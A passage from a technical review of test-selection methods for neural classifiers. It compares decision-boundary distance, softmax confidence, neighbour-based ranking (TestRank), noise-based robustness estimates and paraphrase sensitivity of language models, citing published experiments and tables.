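On CIFAR-100 the scores are nearly tied, though distance has a slightly better AURC. On ImageNet distance is worse on every measure. Its AUROC is 0.847, below the 0.864 that softmax confidence achieves on an ordinary ResNet-50, so the slower score on the specially trained network did worse than the standard baseline. Five networks are too few to establish the cause, especially since accuracy falls as the number of classes rises.

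### Why longer distances need not improve the ranking

Yan and Weng tested on ResNet-18 whether adversarial training, which makes a network less fragile, makes distance a better guide to errors. They also tried the reverse, training on perturbations that lower the loss for every image. The medians below are in units of 10⁻⁴.

| Training | Median distance, correct | Median distance, wrong | AUROC |
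|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.91 | 1.67 | 0.829 |
| Adversarial | 33.38 | 4.91 | 0.825 |
| Reversed | 2.49 | 0.45 | 0.825 |

Adversarial training multiplied the median distance by 3.7 for correct predictions and by 2.9 for wrong ones. This was close to multiplying every distance by the same number, which would not change the ranking. A network that has become less sensitive to small changes is also less sensitive around the test images it gets wrong. The ratio between the two medians grew from 5.3 to 6.8, but AUROC depends on how much the two groups overlap, which medians don't measure.

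On WRN-28, the same kinds of training did improve the ranking. The AUROC of distance rose from 0.926 with ordinary training to 0.955 with adversarial training, 0.950 with the reversed version and 0.959 with RAT. Adversarial training lengthens the distances and the reversed version shortens them, yet both helped almost equally, so longer distances probably don't explain the improvement.

The RAT runs also used Mixup, which trains the network on blends of two images and their labels. A WRN-28 trained with Mixup and no adversarial perturbations reached an AUROC of 0.934, compared with 0.898 for softmax confidence on the ordinary network. If the adversarial and reversed runs also used Mixup and the ordinary run did not, Mixup may account for much of the improvement in the RAT, adversarial and reversed runs. RAT's lead over adversarial training was only 0.004, less than the variation between runs,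 so there is little evidence that treating wrong training images differently makes a difference.

### What distance adds to confidence

*Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points* (2019) proposed distance as a measure of trust because many wrong predictions have very high softmax confidence. Distance can flag some of these errors because it also depends on how quickly the scores change around the input.

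As in DeepFool's first step, the distance to the boundary with a rival class is roughly the logit gap divided by the Euclidean norm of that gap's gradient. Softmax confidence depends on the logit gaps but not on the gradient, so two inputs can swap places when the ranking changes from confidence to distance:

| Input | Logit gap | Gradient norm | Approximate distance | Confidence with two classes |
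|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 20 | 0.1 | 0.88 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.73 |

A confidence ranking puts B ahead of A for checking because B's logit gap is smaller. A distance ranking puts A first because A's gap shrinks four times as fast, so a smaller change closes it. Ranking by distance lets a reviewer find the error sooner if the model is confidently wrong about A, but it makes the ranking worse if A is correct and B is wrong.

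The estimate can be unreliable, because boundaries can be highly nonlinear even locally, as *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) found.

If the gradient norm were the same for every input, distance would rank inputs in the same order as the logit gap. Many adversarially trained networks come close to this. Ngnawé and colleagues used FAB to estimate the distance for every test image in 32 such networks, then compared the resulting order with that of the logit gap. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs of images that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order. The correlation was between 0.68 and 0.85 for 30 of the networks, so the rankings agreed on 84% to 93% of pairs. In these networks the logit gap can largely replace a distance search. For the other two networks the correlations were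 0.28 and 0.43, so the rankings agreed on only 64% and 72% of pairs.

Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that the rankings agree when the layers before the last one stretch distances by roughly the same factor everywhere.

### Bounds on confidence from feature-space distance

The last layer of a typical classifier is linear. It turns the features computed by the earlier layers into logits, using one weight vector per class. The linear formula for distance (the logit gap divided by the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors) is therefore exact in feature space.

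This ties the distance to softmax confidence, which equals 1 divided by (1 + the sum of e^(−gap) over all rivals). Let d be the distance to the nearest boundary in feature space, n the number of classes, and m and M the shortest and longest weight differences between any two classes. Every rival's gap is at least d × m, and the gap for the rival with the nearest boundary is at most d × M. Therefore

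1 / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−dm)) ≤ confidence ≤ 1 / (1 + e^(−dM))

Yousefzadeh (2023), in *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning*, derives these bounds and applies them to a vision transformer with the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Its shortest weight difference is 0.876 and its longest is 0.969, which gives these limits:

| Distance in feature space | Lowest possible confidence | Highest possible confidence |
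|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

The average distance in this network is 5, so a typical input must have a confidence of about 90% or more. An input can have low confidence only if it is near a boundary in feature space.

Yousefzadeh also gives a tighter lower bound, which replaces m with the weight difference for the class whose boundary is nearest. This bound can fail because a class with a more distant boundary may have a larger logit. In the earlier three-class example, the runner-up was 2 logits behind with a weight difference of 4, and the third-placed class was 3 behind with a difference of 10. The tighter formula gives a lower bound of 0.91 on the confidence, but the true confidence is 0.84.

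The weight differences in the transformer all have similar lengths, so ranking its inputs by feature-space distance is almost the same as ranking them by logit gap. Any large disagreement between the logit gap and the distance in input space must then come from the earlier layers, which determine how far the features move when the pixels change. The bounds do not cover those layers. An input can be far from the boundary in feature space, and so have high confidence, even though a tiny change to its pixels would move it across.

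Confidence also depends on every rival class, whereas distance depends only on the nearest boundary. With one rival 2 logits behind, confidence is 88%. With twenty rivals all 2 logits behind, it is 27%, although the distance may be the same. This matters more when there are many classes. If the transformer had 1,000 classes and the same range of weight differences, a distance of 5 would guarantee a confidence of only 7% instead of 90%. Distance may do worse than confidence on ImageNet partly for this reason.

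Because confidence depends on every rival, a confidence ranking can change with the scale of the logits. Suppose one input has rivals 1 and 10 logits behind, and another has two rivals that are both 1.5 behind. Their confidences are 0.73 and 0.69, so the second looks more suspect. Doubling all the logits changes the confidences to 0.88 and 0.91, so the first looks more suspect. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, identify this sensitivity as a weakness of softmax scores and propose scores based on margins between the raw logits. Rankings by logit gap or by exact distance do not depend on the scale.

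### Testing sensitivity at a fixed logit gap

Among inputs with similar logit gaps, such as A and B in the example, distance predicts wrong answers better than the gap only if predictions with steeper gradients are wrong more often.

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested a closely related condition. They applied six mild changes to each image: a 2° rotation, extra brightness, extra contrast, noise, blur and JPEG compression. For each change they measured the displacement, which is the Euclidean length of the resulting change in the logits. To flip the prediction, a rival's logit has to gain on the predicted class's by at least the gap. The smallest displacement that can do this splits the work equally between the two logits, so a flip requires

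gap ≤ √2 × displacement

The prediction for an image with a gap of 2 cannot flip unless the displacement is at least 1.41. Whether a change flips a prediction therefore depends on the gap, which can be computed from the original output, and on how the logits move.

To test displacement separately from logit gap, Kalita and Singh sorted the images into ten groups by gap and checked whether displacement distinguished wrong predictions from correct ones within each group. Across 84 runs covering seven networks and four datasets, the AUROC averaged 0.515, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance, and exceeded 0.5 in only 37 runs. Wrong predictions flipped more often overall, but mainly because they had smaller logit gaps.

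One score combined the share of changes that left the prediction intact with the stability of the confidence. It also predicted errors less well than softmax confidence alone, with an average AUROC of 0.819 against 0.876 for the convolutional networks in these runs. It needed seven forward passes per image instead of one.

This evidence counts against the idea that sensitivity generally reveals errors that cannot be detected from the logits, but it does not rule out the gain that Yan and Weng measured on CIFAR-10. The six changes were the same for every image, whereas a distance search looks for the direction in which each prediction is weakest. Displacement under a mild blur could be unrelated to correctness even if the steepest gradient is related to it.

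The two studies also differ on confident predictions. Among predictions with at least 90% confidence, Kalita and Singh found that the share of changes a prediction survived was no better than chance at finding errors, with an AUROC of 0.508, while the logit gap scored 0.773. Yan and Weng found that distance lost less of its accuracy than confidence scores as they restricted the test to more confident predictions. A count of survived changes has only seven possible values. Most confident predictions survive all six changes and tie for the top score, but distance can still rank them.

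Sensitivity was more useful on noisy images. On versions of CIFAR-10 with four kinds of added noise, the combined stability score of Kalita and Singh beat the logit gap by 0.05 to 0.11 in AUROC. The networks were overconfident on these images, with an average confidence 38 percentage points above their accuracy. Blur was the most informative change and had an AUROC of 0.878 on its own, compared with 0.753 for the logit gap. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes afterwards probably depended on the noise. On blurred images, the stability score was about 0.04 worse than the logit gap.

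## Errors far from the boundary and correct answers near it

Mistakes tend to lie closer to the decision boundary than correct predictions, but the two groups overlap. Li, Li and colleagues (2021) object in *TestRank* that a well-trained classifier gets most inputs near the boundary right. Some errors also lie far from the boundary, and ranking by nearness puts them last.

In the earlier example, inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 10, the correct class changes at 5, and the model's boundary is at 5.3. If inputs between 9 and 9.5 belonged to the same class as those below 5, but the model had not learned this, these errors would be at least 3.7 from the boundary. Someone labelling the closest inputs first would have to label 74% of the pool before finding any of them. Labelling the same number of inputs in random order would find about three-quarters of these errors.

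It is harder to establish how many real errors are like this. Li, Li and colleagues plotted the confidence of a CIFAR-10 classifier and reported that most wrong predictions had high values. But their formula for confidence is 1 minus the sum of the squared class probabilities, which is highest when the model is least certain. If they plotted that formula, the high values mean that the model was uncertain about most of its wrong predictions, which is what a useful ranking needs.

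In *In Defense of Simple Techniques for Neural Network Test Case Selection*, Bao, Sha and colleagues (2023) show a horse that a CIFAR-10 network classified as a bird and a truck that it classified as a cat, both with 99% confidence. These confident errors are not necessarily far from the boundary, and most of the evidence on this objection concerns confidence rather than distance.

### How far errors arise

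Biased training data can make a model wrong about a whole region of inputs instead of a thin strip along the boundary. Li, Li and colleagues deliberately trained some of their models with unequal shares of each class. In one of these models, many errors fell in two classes that had too few training images. They also name limited model capacity as a possible cause.

Wrong labels cause errors far from the boundary in two ways. If annotators consistently gave one kind of training image the wrong class, the model learns that class and can be as confident on those images as on any others. If the wrong label is in the test set, the evaluation counts a correct prediction as an error, and that prediction can be at any distance from the boundary.

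A model can also lack a feature it needs. Suppose two species of mushroom differ only in their gills, and a network has learned to use only the cap. Ranking inputs from these species by distance cannot separate the network's errors from its correct answers, because the errors will be no closer to the boundary.

Distribution shift, where new inputs differ from the training data, can have a similar effect. In *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022) give the example of a network that may mistake an implant in an ultrasound image for something relevant to cancer if its training data contained few implants. They also describe feature collapse, in which a network gives an unfamiliar input nearly the same features as a familiar one. The last layer then treats the two inputs alike, so the unfamiliar one can receive a confident answer.

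### Inputs with no single right label

For some inputs near the boundary, the model's prediction is neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. Weiss and colleagues call an input x truly ambiguous if P(c | x), the probability that x belongs to class c, is above zero for more than one class. An example is a handwritten digit that half of experts would read as a 3 and half as an 8. This ambiguity depends on the task, but the decision boundary depends on the model, so the boundary can also run close to a clear image or to one that belongs to no class.

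Truly ambiguous inputs may be a small share of those ranked highest. Weiss and colleagues searched by hand for ambiguous digits among the 300 of 10,000 MNIST test digits with the highest softmax entropy under a classifier, and found 18. Some of the other 282 were not valid digits, and others were clear digits that the model was unsure about. The manual selection was subjective, and the ranking used entropy instead of boundary distance.

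On the number line, an error near the boundary reveals a fault when the input's correct label is clear. Suppose inputs between 4.9 and 5.1 are ambiguous and those just outside this range have one clear label. A well-trained model would put its boundary inside the range. This model's boundary is at 5.3, so it is wrong about every input between 5.1 and 5.3.

- **An input at 5.2** reveals a fault, because its label is clear and the model gets it wrong.
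- **An input at 5.35** also reveals a fault, even though the model gets it right, because the boundary should not be so close to a clear input.
- **An input at 5.0** reveals only an unclear input. Annotators may disagree with the model's answer, but they may also disagree with each other.

Weiss and colleagues argue that training on clear inputs from the misclassified strip would improve the model, while training on ambiguous ones might not. They offer this as an illustration, and it applies only to valid inputs. If any change to the pixels were allowed, almost every clear image would be close to some part of the boundary, and the test would find faults everywhere.

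AmbiGuess generates ambiguous images so that ambiguity can be studied directly. It trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a few numbers and reconstructs them, on two classes at a time. Training pushes the two classes into separate clusters, and AmbiGuess then reconstructs images from points between the clusters. When networks had similar images in their training data, their accuracy on the ambiguous digits was 53%, but the true class was among their top two choices 98% of the time. In nearly all of the errors, then, the true class was the network's second choice.

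Weiss and colleagues then compared 16 scores by how well they separated four kinds of difficult input from ordinary test images. The table gives the AUROC of two of these scores. Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) is high when an input's network activations are far from those of training inputs in its predicted class.

| Difficult inputs | Softmax confidence, digits | DSA, digits | Softmax confidence, clothing | DSA, clothing |
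|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| Corrupted, such as by noise | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Altered to fool the model | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| From the other dataset | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

Softmax confidence is best at finding ambiguous images, while DSA is better at finding the other three kinds. DSA fails on ambiguous images partly because the training data in this setup included similar images, which made the ambiguous ones unsurprising.

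Unfamiliar and ambiguous inputs also need different responses. An expert can label an ultrasound image that shows an unfamiliar implant, and the label is useful for training. When an image contains too little information to tell whether the patient has cancer, Weiss and colleagues suggest reporting a probability so that the patient can decide about further tests. They recommend giving ambiguous inputs high priority in testing but low priority, or none, in retraining. A single ranking cannot give an input both priorities, so annotators need a way to mark it as unclear instead of having to choose a class.

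### Stress tests with deliberately difficult inputs

Hu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Test Selection Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, tested rankings on inputs designed to defeat them. They used five image datasets with two models each. A genetic algorithm repeatedly changed the contrast, brightness, blur or noise of test images and kept the most promising results. It searched for two kinds of input:

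- **Uncertain but correct.** On the ten-class datasets, the predicted class had a probability of at most 0.5 and led the runner-up by at most 0.01.
- **Confident but wrong.** On the same datasets, the wrong class had a probability above 0.95.

In separate experiments, Hu and colleagues added each kind of input to the original test set. The number added equalled the labelling budget, 10% of the original set. They measured test relative coverage (TRC), the number of errors found divided by the most that could have been found within the budget.

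| Method | TRC, original data | TRC, with uncertain correct inputs added | Share of added confident errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.14 | 0.13 | 9% |
| Softmax confidence | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0% |
| DeepGini | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0% |
| DSA | 0.61 | 0.16 | 9% |
| PRIMA | 0.55 | 0.30 | 7% |
| ATS | 0.67 | 0.39 | 1% |

DeepGini ranks inputs by the formula that Li, Li and colleagues call confidence. PRIMA makes many small changes to the inputs and the model and learns which patterns of changed predictions indicate errors. ATS selects inputs with varied patterns of output probabilities.

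When the pool included correctly classified inputs with low confidence, ranking by softmax confidence found fewer errors than random selection. This was almost guaranteed, because the genetic algorithm selected inputs for low confidence and added enough of them to use up the whole budget. A distance ranking would probably fail too. Class probabilities of 0.50 and 0.49 correspond to a logit gap of 0.02, so the boundary is very close unless the gap changes unusually slowly around the input.

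The result for confident errors is harder to apply to boundary distance because Hu and colleagues selected these errors by confidence, although they describe them as far from the boundary. They limited the noise to 0.05 per pixel on every dataset except MNIST. If that limit covers the whole change, an error made by adding noise to a correctly classified image is within 0.05 of a point with a different prediction, so its boundary distance is at most 0.05. This maximum is still more than 50 times the median distance of correct predictions in Yan and Weng's ordinarily trained network, so some of these errors may be far from the boundary and others close. Hu and colleagues did not test a ranking by minimum perturbation.

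They also retrained the models on the selected inputs. On average, accuracy rose by 2.7 percentage points with the original data and by 1.5 with confident errors in the pool, but it fell by 0.3 with uncertain correct inputs. These averages are hard to interpret because half of the added inputs went into the new test set. The original model classified every uncertain correct input correctly, but only by a tiny margin, so almost any retraining would turn some of them into errors. Even random selection reduced accuracy by 1.0 point in this setting.

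Because Hu and colleagues constructed the difficult inputs, their experiments show how badly a ranking can fail but not how often it does. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, studied 15 selection methods on images, text and Android apps under five kinds of distribution shift. They found no clear difference in performance between the kinds of shift. Of the 26 earlier papers they surveyed, 23 had focused mainly on original test data, so there is little other evidence about how rankings perform after a shift.

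### Adding information from similar inputs

One reply to the objection is to combine nearness with other signals. TestRank does this by using labels that a team already has. If the model was wrong about several similar inputs, it is more likely to be wrong about a new one, even if its prediction is confident. The method has six steps:

1. Run the model on every input and keep the logits.
2. Convert every input into a list of features using a separate network, BYOL, which learns from images without labels.
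3. Link each input to the 100 inputs with the most similar features, giving closer neighbours stronger links. To save time, leave out links between two unlabelled inputs.
4. Train a graph neural network to predict which labelled inputs the model got wrong. Each of its two layers mixes an input's features with those of its neighbours.
5. Take the 32 numbers that the first layer produces for each input and combine them with the logits. Feed both into a small network that has learned from the labelled inputs to estimate the probability of an error.
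6. Rank the unlabelled inputs by this probability.

Li, Li and colleagues tested TestRank on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and STL10 (larger photographs in ten classes). They trained three models per dataset and gave models B and C unequal shares of the classes. The baselines were random order, DeepGini, DSA, MCP (which spreads the budget across pairs of classes) and a score based on randomly switching off parts of the network. DeepGini was the best baseline for all nine models.

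The table shows the percentage of errors among the top-ranked inputs, averaged over all budgets up to the total number of errors. "Neighbours only" is TestRank without the logits.

| Dataset | Model | Random | DeepGini | Neighbours only | TestRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A | 30 | 67 | 51 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10 | B | 34 | 68 | 59 | 88 |
| CIFAR-10 | C | 34 | 71 | 75 | 86 |
| SVHN | A | 10 | 63 | 44 | 66 |
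| SVHN | B | 12 | 64 | 51 | 76 |
| SVHN | C | 23 | 82 | 94 | 95 |
| STL10 | A | 39 | 70 | 60 | 79 |
| STL10 | B | 43 | 73 | 72 | 81 |
| STL10 | C | 46 | 73 | 80 | 89 |

TestRank beat DeepGini by an average of 7 points on the A models and 14 on the B and C models. This fits the idea that neighbours help most when biased training data has produced clusters of errors. However, Li, Li and colleagues did not count errors far from the boundary separately, so some of the gain may come from better ordering near it.

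The comparison also favours TestRank because about a fifth of each test pool already had labels, which DeepGini does not use. If those labels cover only some kinds of input, TestRank may overlook errors in the rest. TestRank took 747 seconds to rank the CIFAR-10 inputs, while DeepGini took 9 seconds.

When Li, Li and colleagues replaced the separate feature network with the tested model's own features, the score fell by 6 to 16 points on the six models they tried, with an average fall of 9.3 points. They report an average of 6.2, apparently because they divided the total by nine instead of six.

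### A simpler combination, and conflicting results

Without using any labels, Bao and colleagues averaged the class probabilities of each input's ten nearest neighbours, then averaged the result with the network's probabilities for the input itself. The horse that the network classified as a bird with 99% confidence had neighbours that it classified as horses with at least 99% confidence. Averaging gives bird and horse a probability of about 50% each, which moves the image to the top of the ranking. The network classified an aeroplane correctly with only 32% confidence, but its five closest neighbours had an average confidence of 98%, which would raise its own to 65% and move it down the ranking.

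Bao and colleagues compared this averaging method with TestRank's official code on 15 models, using a measure that depends on the average position of the errors in the ranking. Some version of the method came first on 12 models, and TestRank came first on three. Having eight versions gave the method more chances to win, but a single version (softmax confidence with separately learned features) still beat TestRank on 11 models. The same version beat softmax confidence without averaging on 14.

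TestRank beat that version in four cases, all on B or C models, probably because averaging helps only when the neighbours' predictions differ from the input's own. If the model confidently makes the same error across a whole cluster, the neighbours' predictions match the input's, and only labels can reveal the error. Averaging also made the ranking worse on corrupted images of clothing, where the neighbours' predictions may have been as unreliable as the input's own.

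Bao and colleagues found TestRank ahead of DeepGini on 11 of 15 models, but Hu and colleagues found it far behind, with a TRC of 0.25 on the original data compared with 0.69 for DeepGini. Hu and colleagues adapted the code to their own setup, which may explain the difference. In their stress test, TestRank found 14% of the added confident errors on average, but this was mostly due to one model, where it found 87%. On the other nine it averaged 6%, which is worse than random selection.

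A newer method by Li, Chen and colleagues combines ambiguity with how atypical an input is. The experiments with TestRank and neighbour averaging support combining signals in general, but both methods measure nearness to the boundary from the model's outputs, so the experiments do not show how much information about an input's neighbours would improve a ranking by minimum perturbation.

A team can also choose some of the inputs it labels at random. In the stress test, random selection found 9% of the added confident errors because it selected about one input in eleven, while softmax confidence and DeepGini found none. A random sample contains few errors far from the boundary when they are rare, but the team can use it to estimate how many there are.

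## Which changes to an input should count

An input's distance to the decision boundary depends on the norm and on whether the search may change the input in any way or only in ways that could happen in practice. Either choice can change the order of a ranking.

### How the norm reorders inputs

Suppose a two-class model takes four-pixel inputs and its logit gap changes at a constant rate around each input. The linear formula is then exact, and the choice of norm affects only the divisor, which is either the gradient's Euclidean length or the sum of its entries' absolute values.

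| Input | Logit gap | Gradient of the gap | Euclidean distance | Largest-change distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2/2 = 1.0 | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| B | 2.4 | (3, 0, 0, 0) | 2.4/3 = 0.8 | 2.4/3 = 0.8 |

B is more fragile than A in the Euclidean norm, but the order reverses in the largest-change norm. The prediction for A depends a little on every pixel, and that norm counts lowering all four by 0.5 as a change of only 0.5. The prediction for B depends on only one pixel, so changing the other three has no effect on it.

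The rankings under the two norms can differ more for larger images. For an image of n numbers, the Euclidean distance is between 1 and √n times the largest-change distance, and √n is 28 for an MNIST digit and 55 for a CIFAR-10 photograph. The two norms could rank two digits in opposite orders even if one were 27 times as far from the boundary as the other in the Euclidean norm. That would take an extreme case, with one digit's gradient spread evenly over the image and the other's confined to a single pixel.

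Neither norm is right for every use. The largest-change norm suits a sensor whose error has a fixed limit at each pixel. The number of altered pixels is a better measure when the concern is a few dead pixels. If no pixel may change by more than 1, B needs one altered pixel to cross the decision boundary and A needs two, so B is more fragile by this measure.

### The nearest boundary point as a worst case

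The minimum perturbation points in the direction where the prediction is easiest to change, and random noise almost never does. Suppose we add independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each of the 784 pixels of a digit. The Euclidean length of the noise is about 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. If the boundary is flat and 0.3 away, the noise is about nine times as long as the minimum perturbation. But only the component of the noise towards the boundary can flip the prediction, and its standard deviation is just 0.1. It has to exceed 0.3, which is three standard deviations, and this happens about once in 740 samples.

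Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, illustrate the difference between worst-case and average-case robustness with two inputs. Within a given radius, 99% of the points around one input keep its prediction, while only 1% of the points around the other do. Both count as equally fragile under a worst-case test, because each has at least one point within that radius that flips the prediction.

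If the boundary is a single flat surface and the noise is the same everywhere, the probability that a prediction stays the same under the noise is Φ(d/σ), where d is the Euclidean distance to the boundary, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations. This probability rises with distance, so ranking inputs by either one gives the same order.

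Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, argue that the shortest distance is not enough when the boundary bends or the noise differs between inputs. In one of their cases, a rule assigns a class only if two measurements both exceed their limits, so the boundary is a right angle. The table shows two inputs inside the corner under noise with a standard deviation of 1.

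| Input | Margin over first limit | Margin over second limit | Distance | Chance of a flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 10 | 1 | 16% |
| Q | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 22% |

Q is farther from the boundary than P, but Q's prediction flips more often because it stays the same only if both measurements stay above their limits (0.885 × 0.885 = 0.783). A distance ranking would put P first.

The direction and size of the noise matter too. If a thermometer is less accurate at high temperatures, a hot reading is more likely to cross the boundary than a cold one at the same distance. Scher and Trügler consider correcting for this by using the probability density of the noise at the nearest boundary point. This would account for the thermometer's varying accuracy, but not for the second edge of the corner.

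One study compared ranking inputs by their distance to the decision boundary with ranking them by the chance that noise flips the prediction. It used two small standard datasets and a model that predicts fog at Graz airport in Austria. The real noise in the two standard datasets was unknown, so the study tested several noise sizes. The two rankings partly differed at every size. They agreed most at a size that depended on the classifier, whereas the size of real noise depends on the application.

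The weather data for the fog model included ten alternative estimates for each hour, which Scher and Trügler used to work out how uncertain each input was. No prediction had more than a 50% chance of changing, and many had almost no chance. DeepFool's distances could not have shown this because they don't account for the size of the errors in the weather data.

### Estimating the chance of a changed answer

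The simplest estimate adds random noise to an input many times and counts how often the prediction flips. Han and colleagues point out that the error depends on the number of samples, not the number of dimensions. Scher and Trügler expect the method to fail when there are many input features, because no feasible number of samples could explore the whole space, but estimating a probability does not require that. The main difficulty is rare flips, since it takes thousands of samples to tell an input that flips once in 740 tries from one that never flips. Han and colleagues needed about 10,000 samples per image, which took 20 minutes for 50 images. At that rate, 10,000 images would take 66 hours.

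The faster estimate divides the approximate distances from DeepFool's first step by σ and combines them into one probability, without double-counting noise that crosses two boundaries at once. This took 2 seconds for the 50 images. A more accurate version, which averages over a few noisy copies of each image, took 6 seconds. Unlike the minimum distance, both versions rate an input with several boundaries nearby as more fragile than an input with only one.

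Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, fit a curve to the samples instead of counting flips:

1. Make 1,000 copies of the input and change each pixel at random by no more than ε.
2. For each copy, record the highest probability that the model gives to any class other than its original prediction.
3. Test whether these values follow a normal distribution. If they don't, replace each value x with (x^λ − 1)/λ, choosing λ to make the distribution as normal as possible, and test again. If the second test fails, return no result.
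4. Use the mean and standard deviation to calculate how often the value would stay below a threshold, such as 60%.

For one CIFAR-10 image, the recorded values had a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold of 0.6 is 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a robustness score of about 96%.

That score counts only confident mistakes. A rival class with more than 50% of the probability is already the predicted class, and when its mean probability is 0.499, this happens in almost half of the copies. Levy and Katz set the threshold at 60% because they expect a safety-critical system to warn its operator when confidence is low. A team that wants to rank inputs by how often the answer changes would need a different cut-off.

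RoMA took 37 minutes to process the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with ε = 0.04 and returned a result for 90% of them. The other 10% would be left out of a ranking. The fitted curve may also be unreliable for rare flips, because 1,000 samples contain few values at the extreme end where those flips occur.

None of this shows that the chance of a flip identifies wrong answers better than distance does. Scher and Trügler deliberately do not consider whether a prediction is correct, and Kalita and Singh's mild image changes revealed little about errors beyond what the logit gap already showed.

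### Searching among realistic images

Random noise is only one kind of natural change. A digit can also have a different slant, and a car can have a different shape or colour. Such changes alter many pixels, so they look large in any pixel norm.

A generative model builds an image from a list of numbers called a latent vector, and small changes to these numbers tend to produce another plausible image. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) presents Mimicry, a tool that uses this to search for plausible images near the decision boundary. Mimicry generates an image of one class and finds the class that the tested model ranks second. It then generates an image of that second class and blends the two latent vectors. Some layers of the vector control shape and others control texture or colour, so Mimicry gives each layer its own blending weight.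 An optimiser adjusts the weights until the tested model gives both classes nearly the same probability.

Weißl and colleagues asked about 20 people per dataset which classes they could recognise in the resulting images.

| Dataset | Any class | Original class | Model's second choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 97% | 46% | 42% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 94% | 42% | 28% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 87% | 24% | 33% |
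| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 80% | 47% | 9% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 71% | 19% | 6% |

On MNIST, people saw the two digits about equally often in blends at the model's boundary. These images were unclear to people too, so being close to the boundary is not a fault in the model. On CIFAR-10, people who recognised either class usually saw the original one, which suggests that the model's boundary was too close to that class. On ImageNet, only a quarter of the answers named either of the two blended classes, and 46% named a different class.

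Sinvad, an older tool that adds random changes to the latent vectors of a simpler generator, produced recognisable images less often on every dataset. On CIFAR-10, 59% of its images were recognisable. The two tools were almost equal on ImageNet, where people recognised the original class more often in Sinvad's images. Weißl and colleagues explain that Sinvad mostly blurred the ImageNet photographs, leaving the original object visible.

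Mimicry creates new test images and does not rank existing ones. To rank a set of photographs this way, a team would first have to find a latent vector that reproduces each photograph, and any mismatch would add error. Mimicry is also slow, taking about 80 seconds per small image, or nine days for 10,000.

### Tables of features

Many classifiers work on tables, where each input is a row of features such as income, age and occupation. In *Discovering Boundary Values of Feature-based Machine Learning Classifiers through Exploratory Datamorphic Testing*, Zhu and Bayley (2021) search for pairs of rows on either side of the boundary, meaning rows within a chosen distance of each other that the classifier puts in different classes. Their method works with numerical features, categorical features or both, but it needs a distance function that covers all of them.

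Choosing a distance function is difficult because the features have different units. Suppose a lender's model would change its answer for one applicant if their income rose by €2,000, and for another if their age changed by 3 years. With income in euros, the distances are 2,000 and 3, so the second applicant looks closer to the decision boundary. If income is measured in thousands of euros instead, the distances are 2 and 3, and the first applicant looks closer.

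Dividing each feature by its standard deviation makes the units irrelevant, but it still treats a typical difference in income as equivalent to a typical difference in age, although a stated income is more likely to be wrong than a date of birth. A noise model can include how likely each feature is to be wrong. For categorical features, Scher and Trügler suggest a table of probabilities that one category turns into another, for instance because a clerk ticks the wrong box.

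They give the example of an insurer whose model rejects a customer. If the customer challenges the decision, the insurer would like to show that slightly different data would have led to the same result. It could check every decision in advance and have a person reassess the least robust ones.

### Reworded questions

In text, the smallest change is an edit to a word or a letter. The number of edits is a poor measure of distance because adding the single word "not" to a film review can reverse its meaning, and a good classifier should then change its answer. The search for the decision boundary therefore has to exclude edits that change the correct answer. *Brittlebench* (2026) accepts a rewording of a question if the expected answer stays the same and no necessary information is lost.

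An alternative is to perturb the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language model. *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2025) extends RoMA to language models in this way. The method works with any small numerical change, but a perturbed embedding may not correspond to a real word.

Most research on language models measures how often rewording an input changes the answer, rather than looking for the smallest change that flips it. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used a language model to paraphrase questions from four benchmarks. They discarded paraphrases that shared too many words with the original or failed either of two automatic checks of meaning. They then tested 13 models from 2025 or earlier, using settings that removed randomness from the answers.

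Rewording the questions usually changed average accuracy by no more than 5 percentage points, but results on individual questions were much less stable. On short factual questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy by majority vote over the different wordings was only 2.3 points below its accuracy on the original wording. Yet the majority result (correct, incorrect or not attempted) differed from the original result for 22% of the questions, and at least two wordings led to different results for 40%.

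Faulty paraphrases could account for part of the second figure. Human annotators agreed that 92% to 98% of sampled paraphrases kept the original meaning. If 5% of paraphrases were faulty, 23% of questions with five paraphrases would have at least one that was faulty. The majority vote is less sensitive to faulty paraphrases.

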